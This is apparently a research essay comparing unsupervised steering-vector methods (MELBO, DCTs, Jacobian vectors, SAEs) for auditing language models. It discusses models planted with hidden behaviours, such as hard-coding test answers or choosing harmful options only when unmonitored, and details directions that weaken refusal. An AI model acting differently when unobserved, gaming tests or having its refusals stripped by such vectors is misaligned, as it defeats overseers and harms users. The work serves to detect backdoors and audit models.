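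With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many text openings for the target model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. SAEs provided little benefit overall, and steering with a contrastive honesty vector lowered success to 22.3%. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, which misled the agent. A second steering vector, built from the starts of confessions, was among the better tools that use a model's internals and beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

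SAEs did help in some cases. One model was trained on documents describing its scepticism about AI regulation. The agent identified this scepticism in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with SAE features. Several of those features concerned AI governance. Another model's hidden behaviour was to cheat on coding problems by hard-coding the test answers. The SAE surfaced features for the input format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions and didn't work out the behaviour. A low score can therefore reflect the agent's use of a tool as much as the tool's output.

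Sheshadri and colleagues steered at layer 40 and used SAE features at layer 50 only to describe activations, so the audit doesn't rank SAE directions against steering directions. Both steering vectors were contrastive, and the 13 sets included neither MELBO nor a DCT.

How well someone builds a vector may matter more than its type. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a new honesty vector, applied in a different way, raised discovery to between 83% and 91% on two groups of these models, compared with 35% to 39% for the original honesty tool. Both groups had learned their behaviour from documents, which makes them easier to audit, and the best black-box tool had already reached 83% to 87% on them. Still, such a large gap within one method suggests that a single implementation is not enough to judge MELBO or SAEs.

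Cywiński and colleagues got better results from SAEs. On models trained to keep a secret, descriptions of active SAE features helped an auditor in most settings when the questions didn't ask for the secret outright, though words decoded straight from the activations helped more. Both worked less well on direct questions, since a model can refuse those without representing the secret then. Any method that reads activations has this limit, but a search that adds vectors might avoid it. Cywiński and colleagues also warn that training can bias a model's activations towards its secret, which makes reading them look unrealistically effective.

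One planted target, the Poser models, allows a comparison between contrastive and optimised vectors. These models choose a harmful option in fictional scenarios only when the prompt implies that nobody is monitoring them. Their creators built contrastive vectors using only prompts on which the models behave well. Both adding and subtracting these vectors made the models choose the harmful option, so the vectors hardly represent a choice between harmful and harmless options.

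*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes training a vector on one such prompt to make the harmful answer more likely. Adding the best vector changed the answer on 93% of monitored prompts, and subtracting it changed the answer on 83% of unmonitored ones. With the signs reversed, the figures were only 1% and 16%, respectively. This is a much cleaner result, though it comes from one model and the best of several vectors. The training also used the harmful answer, which a MELBO search wouldn't have. The result shows that a good direction existed and that this contrastive method missed it, but nobody has reported whether an unsupervised search would find it.

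*Beyond Linear Steering* (2025) includes both DCTs and contrastive vectors as baselines for controlling several attributes at once. It tests control over attributes chosen in advance, so it doesn't fill the gap.

### Which version of the DCT works best

In 2024, the designer of DCTs compared the versions on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, an open-weight chat model. The target behavior was refusal, which the model had learned in its normal training. He fitted each version to 2, 4, 6, 8, 12 or 16 harmful requests from a public set, with layer 10 as the source layer and layer 20 as the target layer. He repeated everything with ten random shuffles of the requests.

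Every version supplied 512 directions. For the linear and quadratic versions, these were 256 directions and their negatives. He scored each direction by how far it shifted the start of the model's answer from refusal towards agreement. For each version, he chose the direction that scored best on 32 requests, some of which he had also used for fitting, and tested it on 100 others.

The exponential version scored highest at every number of requests, followed by the quadratic version, a linear version that approximates the Jacobian using a random projection of the target layer, and finally the exact Jacobian. With 512 directions, the exponential version needed 5,120 backward passes, a quarter more than the 4,096 for the full Jacobian. The exponential version's score stopped improving at about 12 requests and may have declined after that, but the error bars were wide.

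He takes the ranking as evidence that real features aren't orthogonal, since the exponential and quadratic versions can return overlapping directions. This is a reasonable explanation for why those versions beat the exact Jacobian, but not for why the random projection did, because the projected version presumably also takes singular vectors, which are orthogonal. Perhaps the projection blurs a few very strong directions unrelated to refusal.

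The comparison was well controlled by the standards of this literature, with the same layers, number of candidates and selection rule throughout. But it measured how well the single best direction worked on new requests, not how many features each version recovered. Many different directions can weaken refusal, so a version could score highest without finding the one the model uses. The score also covered only the start of the answer, and the comparison included no SAE or contrastive vectors.

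### Jacobian vectors against MELBO and contrastive vectors

Power Steering, Ayyub and Strand's Jacobian method, needs little enough compute that searching every pair of layers in a model is practical. For one prompt on Qwen3-8B, searching all pairs with 12 vectors per pair took about 30 minutes on eight A100 GPUs.

Jacobian vectors were compared with MELBO and contrastive vectors on Qwen3-14B, using seven existing evaluations of risky tendencies, such as resistance to being shut down. Both MELBO and the Jacobian vectors steered the model more strongly than contrastive vectors and transferred better between evaluations. The Jacobian vectors closely matched MELBO when the measure was the model's preference between the answer options, but MELBO had a modest advantage when another model judged the text Qwen3-14B wrote.

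An earlier version of this comparison, on two of the datasets, wasn't quite fair to the contrastive method. MELBO and the Jacobian method each produced 12 vectors at layer 7, and the experimenter picked the best after seeing results on the evaluation prompts. The contrastive method had only one vector, at layer 22. The best of 12 equally good but noisy candidates typically scores 1.6 standard deviations above their average, so selection alone could explain part of the other two methods' lead. The contrastive vector used 150 prompts, while the other methods used one. It also never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, whereas the others did at large scales. If the seven-evaluation study kept this design, its ranking of contrastive vectors deserves some caution.

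The close match between MELBO and the Jacobian vectors seems to conflict with the DCT comparison, where the exact Jacobian did worst. One possible reason is that effects can cancel when a linear DCT averages over prompts, which a Jacobian vector from one prompt avoids. The choice of behaviour may also matter, because Jacobian vectors work best when the model is already balanced between two responses, such as refusing and complying, and a small push can change which one it gives. A model with a good backdoor is far from that balance on a clean prompt. If the backdoor activates only above a threshold that a small push doesn't reach, the Jacobian contains no trace of it, while MELBO and an exponential DCT at a larger R might still find it. A planted backdoor would therefore show the differences between these methods more clearly than the behaviours researchers have compared them on so far.

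Jacobian methods also depend on how the experimenter measures change at the target. One researcher averaged Jacobians to the last layer of Gemma-4-31B and found that a few directions appeared to dominate, but steering along them did very little. The model's final normalisation shrinks some coordinates about 30 times more than others, so large changes in those coordinates barely affect the output. Measuring the change after the normalisation removed most of the apparent dominance. It would be sensible to check any comparison with SAEs using measurements from both before and after the normalisation, since MELBO's objective also counts every coordinate equally.

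### Eliciting reasoning that nobody planted

The best-known success of both MELBO and Jacobian vectors is getting a base model to work through sums step by step. MELBO's best vector raised accuracy from 11% to 63%, and the best Jacobian vector raised it from 6% to 90%. The Jacobian test used a newer model and searched 378 pairs of layers, so its higher score isn't evidence that the method is better. The Jacobian vector scored 80% in a further evaluation, as one would expect if some of the original 90% came from picking the best of many vectors. It also improved accuracy on problems of a different form, from 0% to 71% on two-digit additions and from 11% to 84% on chains of operations.

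These results show that both methods can find useful behaviour without being told what to look for. They are weaker evidence of recovery than finding a planted backdoor would be, because nobody knows what the right direction is or how many other useful behaviours the search missed. Step-by-step working is also an easy behaviour to find. Without steering, Qwen3-1.7B-Base already solved 96% of easy word problems, so any vector that stopped it from copying the format of its examples might have helped. The experiments also lack a control model without the capability.

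The projection check described earlier partly makes up for this. For the best arithmetic vector, the ratio to random directions was 3.7 on sums and 0.6 on word problems without mathematics. The top singular vector at the same source layer, which didn't improve accuracy, had a ratio of only 0.3 on sums, so not every Jacobian vector at that layer has a high ratio. These ratios are evidence against the worry that steering worked only by producing a state the model never enters.

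In a space of about 2,000 dimensions, a ratio of 3.7 corresponds to a cosine of only 0.065 between the activation and the vector. Isotropic random directions are also a weak baseline. If the activations varied as though they had only about 150 dimensions, a typical covariance-matched direction would have a ratio of 3.7 too. The contrast between sums and other word problems is harder to explain by high variance alone, which would tend to make a direction score highly on both.

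## Judging the whole set: diversity, coherence and interpretability

A search that recovers a planted behaviour still leaves most of its vectors unexplained. In *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, five of the 100 vectors trained on the base Qwen model brought out a backdoor. Those five hits are no evidence about the other 95 vectors, because replacing the others with random vectors would not have changed the hits. An auditor of an ordinary model has only vectors like those 95 and no known answer to check them against. Experimenters can still measure how many different effects such a set of vectors produces, and whether each effect is consistent enough for someone to describe and predict.

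### Measuring diversity

Geometric diversity depends only on the angles between vectors. Scale the m vectors to length 1, make them the columns of a matrix, and let σᵢ be its singular values. The simplest measure is the mean absolute cosine over all pairs. The condition number, σ_max/σ_min, is large when some vector is nearly a combination of the others. Effective rank estimates how many dimensions the set really uses, and researchers define it in several ways. Venkatesh and Kurapath count the singular values above 1% of the largest. Another definition, the participation ratio, is

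$$r=\frac{\big(\sum_i\sigma_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^4}=\frac{m}{1+(m-1)\,\overline{c^2}}$$

where the bar denotes the mean squared cosine between different vectors. It equals m for orthogonal vectors and 1 for parallel ones.

Behavioural diversity is the number of distinct effects on the model's output. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, measure it with text embeddings, which turn a passage into a vector that reflects its meaning. Let e_{ij} be the embedding of the answer to prompt i under vector j, minus the embedding of the unsteered answer. Then

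$$C_{jk}=\text{the average of }\cos(e_{ij},\,e_{i'k})\text{ over pairs of different prompts }i,i'$$

C_{jj} measures coherence, or how similarly vector j changes different answers. Vectors j and k have distinct effects if C_{jk} is well below both C_{jj} and C_{kk}. Grouping together pairs that fail this test and counting the groups gives the number of behaviours.

| Set | Mean absolute cosine | Condition number | Participation ratio | Main effects |
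|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 orthogonal code vectors | 0 | 1 | 800 | One: writing code |
| 240 DCT vectors | 0.36 | 38 | 6 | One: weaker refusal |
| 240 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions | 0.01 | 1.6 | 227 | Usually none |

The table's first row describes a set with perfect geometric diversity and almost no behavioural diversity. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* starts from a MELBO vector that makes Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. It then trains new vectors at layer 8, one at a time, each to reproduce the original's average activations at layer 16 while staying orthogonal to every earlier vector. With almost any of the first 800 or so, the model responded with code, usually Python but occasionally JavaScript, to a harmful question unrelated to programming. For about the first 700, its next-token predictions barely differed from those under the original vector. From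 about the 1,032nd onwards, with most vectors the model no longer produced code and either refused the question, as it normally would, or answered it.

The measured dimensionality of the DCT vectors depends heavily on the geometric measure used. Their designer concluded from the condition number that they weren't confined to a low-dimensional subspace. By the 1% rule, their effective rank is indeed 240, since the smallest singular value is 2.6% of the largest. But their participation ratio, calculated from the reported mean cosine of 0.36 and standard deviation of 0.19, is only about 6. Both results are correct because the vectors share a few strong axes and differ along many weaker ones.

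Orthogonality doesn't guarantee more behaviours either. Hiramatsu and colleagues tried to split a contrastive "unsafe" vector for Qwen2.5-7B into separate concepts. They trained a small SAE on activation differences and compared its directions with the singular vectors of the same differences. Of the 128 SAE directions, 33 passed their tests for a consistent, relevant and distinct effect. With 128 singular vectors, each tried in both signs, only 11 passed, although the singular vectors are orthogonal and the SAE directions needn't be.

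Behavioural counts also depend on the prompts and the measure. The 240 DCT vectors all weaken refusal on harmful requests, but they might differ on recipes or poems. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added an orthogonal vector to a steering vector, their trait classifiers' scores barely changed. Yet an orthogonal vector of matched length moved Qwen's raw next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector did. Two vectors can therefore have the same effect on formality while changing the rest of the model's output in quite different ways.

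### Why many vectors have one effect

Researchers call this feature multiplicity, and they disagree about its cause. The simplest explanation is that every vector combines one true direction d with other components that have little effect. Such components are easy to find because many directions barely affect the later layers.

For orthogonal copies, this explanation makes a testable prediction. Suppose the behaviour appears when a vector's projection on d reaches t. The squared cosines between d and a set of orthogonal vectors add up to at most 1, so the number of orthogonal copies of length R is at most

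$$n\le\Big(\frac{R}{t}\Big)^2$$

The code vectors had a length of about 20, so 800 copies require t to be at most 0.71. A random vector of length 20 in this model's 2,048 dimensions has a typical projection of 0.44 and exceeds 0.71 about 5% of the time. Nobody seems to have tested whether random vectors of this length also make the model write code. If noisy copies are the whole explanation, roughly one in 20 should, unless its other components disrupt the output.

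The copies are also longer than the original MELBO vector, which makes them look less natural. The original had length 7, and the copies stopped working when shortened to that length. A search that held every vector at length 7 would therefore have rejected them, so fixing the length R partly protects a set from duplicates. But the copying procedure did not penalize length, so shorter copies that work may exist.

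Averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so the average of the first 20 copies was only about 4.5 long. It produced an ordinary refusal, which at first seemed to be evidence against a shared direction. Multiplying averages of the code vectors by √n made the model write code again. The same correction worked less cleanly for copies of three other MELBO vectors. For example, averages of vectors that had made the model pose science problems sometimes weakened refusal instead.

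The write-up of the code experiment gives two other explanations for the copies. The model may store common concepts redundantly, so that it can use whichever direction interferes least with everything else it is representing. This predicts more copies for common concepts, and the procedure did find many more close copies for code and compliance than for the science problems or an alien persona. But this pattern was noticed afterwards, not predicted, and the write-up expresses doubt that a model would need 800 directions for code. Alternatively, the copies may be adversarial, exploiting activations the model never normally produces. Their length supports this, but their success on other prompts is some evidence against it. It would help to check whether any of them is strongly present when the model writes code without steering.

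The DCT vectors allow a better test of noisy copies because their designer both added and removed them. He fitted an exponential DCT to eight harmful requests on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and kept the 240 of 512 directions that scored above an arbitrary cut-off of 5. The score measures how much more likely the model is to start its answer with "Sure" than with "Sorry", so a higher score means weaker refusal.

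| Intervention | Average single vector | Best single vector | Mean of the set | Top singular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add input direction | 7.85 | **14.19** | 9.80 | 10.31 |
| Remove input direction | −2.39 | 5.94 | **7.30** | 6.78 |
| Remove output direction | −3.91 | 1.73 | 2.55 | **2.90** |

The designer concludes that the 240 vectors aren't simply a true direction plus independent noise. If they were, and all were equally good copies, their mean pairwise cosine of 0.36 would imply that each has a cosine of 0.6 with the shared direction. The mean of the set would then have a cosine above 0.99 with that direction and should beat almost every single vector. When added, the mean beat the single vectors' average score but fell well short of the best one. The conclusion seems right, although picking the best of 240 by its test score favours it somewhat, and a component that merely promotes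 the word "Sure" would also raise the score.

The removal results fit a shared direction much better. Removing a vector that has a cosine of 0.6 with d leaves 64% of an activation's component along d, whereas removing the mean would leave less than 1%. The designer suggests that the model normally uses one primary direction to recognise harmful requests, but that adding secondary directions, of which there are many, can also weaken refusal. This would also reconcile his results with earlier work in which removing a single contrastive direction disabled refusal.

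A set of directions can also be a continuous region. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used supervised training to find cones in which every direction controls refusal. Adding any of these directions makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Removing most single DCT vectors doesn't make the model answer harmful requests, so the 240 don't form such a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that orthogonal directions can affect one another through the later layers. They therefore call two directions independent only if intervening on one leaves the other unaffected, and they still found several independent refusal directions. Checking for this kind of independence is a better test for duplicates than measuring the angle between directions, because it accounts for what happens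 after the intervention.

Planting a behaviour could distinguish between these explanations. A rank-one adapter is a change to a weight matrix that reads from one direction and writes to another, so an experimenter who plants a behaviour with it knows both directions exactly. They could then run the copying procedure on a vector that triggers the behaviour. If the procedure returned hundreds of orthogonal copies even though the behaviour was planted through a single direction, a large number of copies would not be evidence that a model stores a concept many times.

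### What copies do to a score against one planted direction

One-to-one matching credits only one vector for each planted feature. If a search returns 240 noisy copies of a single planted direction, the other 239 count as errors. The best copy may have a cosine of only about 0.6 with the planted direction, even though the mean of all 240 could match it almost perfectly.

Orthogonal copies can make the score even more misleading. If 800 orthogonal vectors share the planted direction equally, each has a cosine of at most 0.035 with it. The best of 800 random vectors in 2,048 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.07, so a search could score below chance even if every vector it found triggered the behaviour. Yet the rescaled average of those vectors could lie exactly along the planted direction.

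To avoid this, the experimenter can group vectors by effect before scoring, then compare each group's mean and span with the planted direction. The number of groups is also a fairer measure of how much the search found than the number of vectors. Any score based on spans needs a random control with groups of the same size.

### Testing a description on new prompts

A vector is interpretable if someone can describe its effect from a few outputs and the description also fits other outputs. Hiramatsu and colleagues automated most of the following test. It adds blinding, shuffled descriptions and known vectors to their version because a high-impact search needs them.

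1. Mix the searched vectors with random ones that change the target layer by a similar amount, and with contrastive vectors for known concepts. Hide which is which.
2. Steer the model with each vector on 10 prompts. A language model or a person compares the answers with the unsteered ones and writes one sentence about the difference.
3. Steer on about 100 new prompts. A separate judge scores each answer from 0 to 2 for how well it fits the description.
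4. Repeat the scoring with descriptions from other vectors, and subtract. A vague description such as "less formal" fits many vectors, so it gains little from being attached to the right one.
5. Show the judge all the surviving descriptions together and merge those with the same meaning.

A description such as "repeats itself and loses the thread" can also predict new outputs perfectly, so the experimenter should count broken text separately.

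Random vectors are a necessary baseline because selection improves almost any set. Hiramatsu and colleagues tested 16 SAE directions in each of eight settings, and 36 of the 128 passed. Of 128 random differences between paired activations, 13 passed. The SAE clearly did better, but the random directions that passed had more consistent effects than the unfiltered contrastive vector in five of the seven settings where any passed. Reporting only the consistency of directions that passed would therefore attribute to the search an improvement that came partly from the filter.

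The known vectors provide the other half of the calibration. Suppose the judge accepts a share s of the known vectors, f of the random ones and q of the searched ones. If searched vectors are either as describable as the known ones or no better than random, the describable share is

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

With s = 80%, f = 10% and q = 40%, this gives 43%. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* has no such positive control and does not compare its judges' descriptions with human ones. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) tests a labelling method on known answers, using contrastive vectors for 334 concepts and trained vectors for 119 behaviours. The method, which generates example texts for a direction, identified these vectors about as well as the strongest rival method and significantly better than searching a body of text. However, known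 contrastive vectors may be easier to name than the directions a high-impact search returns.

### Two attempts to describe unsupervised sets

One researcher trained 20 adapters on the chat model Qwen1.5-14B to make its answers differ from the original model's, with a penalty on unconfident predictions to discourage gibberish. For each adapter, he computed a steering vector from the mean change in activations. A language model then wrote separate summaries of how the adapter and the vector changed the answers to 96 new prompts. He used the similarity between the two sets of summaries as a "linearity" score, which ranged from about 0.71 to 0.86.

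He counted five of the 20 as linear, steerable and interpretable. Three had clear effects: more follow-up questions, more preaching and more empathy. The fourth was supposed to add a character to the conversation, but subtracting it reliably produced alliterative, poetic text. The fifth made the model mention being an AI more often, but he later says it did not generalise well. Three in 20 is therefore a safer count, and even five in 20 is compatible with a true rate from 9% to 49%.

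We don't know what score chance alone would produce, because he didn't compare summaries of unrelated adapters. One pair scored 0.80 even though the adapter made the model rude on almost every prompt and its vector failed to reproduce the rudeness. The separate behavioural checks are more convincing. For the empathy vector, a judge compared answers without knowing which model wrote them, and for the follow-up vector he counted question marks. The count stopped working at a high scale, where the model kept asking questions without ending them.

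*ARENA4.0 Capstone* replicated MELBO on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and found several describable effects among 128 vectors trained on one prompt. Three vectors switched the model's output to Vietnamese, German or Chinese, though the German was broken. Two made the model respond like a crisis line, so it answered a question about the nearest airport with a helpline number. Subtracting a vector that weakened refusal made the model decline to write a haiku about flowers. The crisis-line behaviour probably came from deliberate safety training, which would make it a useful known target. An experimenter could compare the two crisis-line vectors with the model's activations on messages from people in distress.

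But the replication doesn't report what share of the 128 vectors had a clear effect, and nobody scored random vectors for comparison. Its non-refusal vector also often made the model list innocent meanings of the request instead of complying, which someone labeling it from one or two outputs would have missed.

### Choosing the steering scale

All these scores depend on R. Raw output diversity can keep rising even when R is large enough to produce nonsense, so the experimenter should count distinct behaviours only among fluent answers.

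The Llama replication tried to find the best R automatically, using a "diversity score" that its authors describe as the mean cosine similarity between embeddings of the completions. By that definition, a higher score would mean less diversity. The score peaked at an R of about 0.7 to 0.75, where the authors also liked the outputs best, and fell to about 0.1 when R exceeded 1. A fall in similarity makes sense at large R, but the score also fell at small R, where steered answers should become nearly identical. The curve would be easier to explain if it showed one minus the similarity, with repetitive nonsense lowering diversity at large R. Under either reading, the peak isn't yet a reliable way to choose R. It also lies above an R of 0.55, where the share of comprehensible answers began to drop.

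The DCT rule, which raises R until the response to random pushes is nonlinear enough, sets R before anyone reads an output. In symbols, with random unit vectors v_ℓ and the Jacobian J of the averaged change Δ, the condition is

$$\sum_\ell\big\lVert\Delta(Rv_\ell)-R\,Jv_\ell\big\rVert^2=\lambda$$

The designer used λ = 0.5 with ten layers between source and target, and found that it worked on several models of around seven billion parameters. As written, the sum grows with the number of random vectors and the typical size of activations. Dividing it by the squared size of the linear prediction would make λ easier to transfer.

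The rule doesn't always give a usable scale for steering. On a version of Mistral-7B trained to resist harmful requests, it set R to 0.21, which elicited nothing meaningful, so the designer multiplied it by four. He had the impression that the best vectors on other models caused no loss of fluency, but he didn't measure this. Random vectors also can't show the scale at which a particular searched vector starts to make the text incoherent. A sensible procedure would start with the rule's value of R, try a few multiples of it, and report how many fluent, distinct behaviours each produces.

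### Using planted behaviours to calibrate the scores

Each of these scores is useful to an auditor only if sets that score better on it are also more likely to contain what the auditor is looking for. Planted behaviours make this testable.

1. Plant several different behaviours, each in its own copy of a model.
2. Run the search many times on each copy, varying the random starts, prompts, layers and R.
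3. Record whether each run finds the planted behaviour.
4. Remove the vectors that found it, then score the rest of the set for diversity, coherence, fluency and interpretability. Leaving them in would let a successful run raise its own score.
5. Compare high-scoring and low-scoring runs within each model, then check the result on a planted behaviour that played no part in choosing the scores.

If low-scoring sets contained the behaviour 30% of the time and high-scoring sets 60%, the experimenter would need about 42 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

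Related work on contrastive vectors suggests that some scores would pass. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) measures how cleanly the activations on two sets of prompts separate. In a synthetic model with known features in superposition, these measures closely tracked how well the recovered vector aligned with the true one. Braun found that contrastive vectors steer more reliably when the differences between individual pairs of activations point the same way. For a high-impact search, the closest equivalent would be how similar the target-layer changes caused by one vector are across prompts, which can be measured without labels.

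The relationship could also be negative for some scores. A search at a small R may return fluent, easily described vectors because it stays near the model's ordinary behaviour. A backdoor, however, may appear only after a larger push that degrades many of the other outputs. Tuning the search for fluent, easily described vectors would then make it worse at finding the backdoor.
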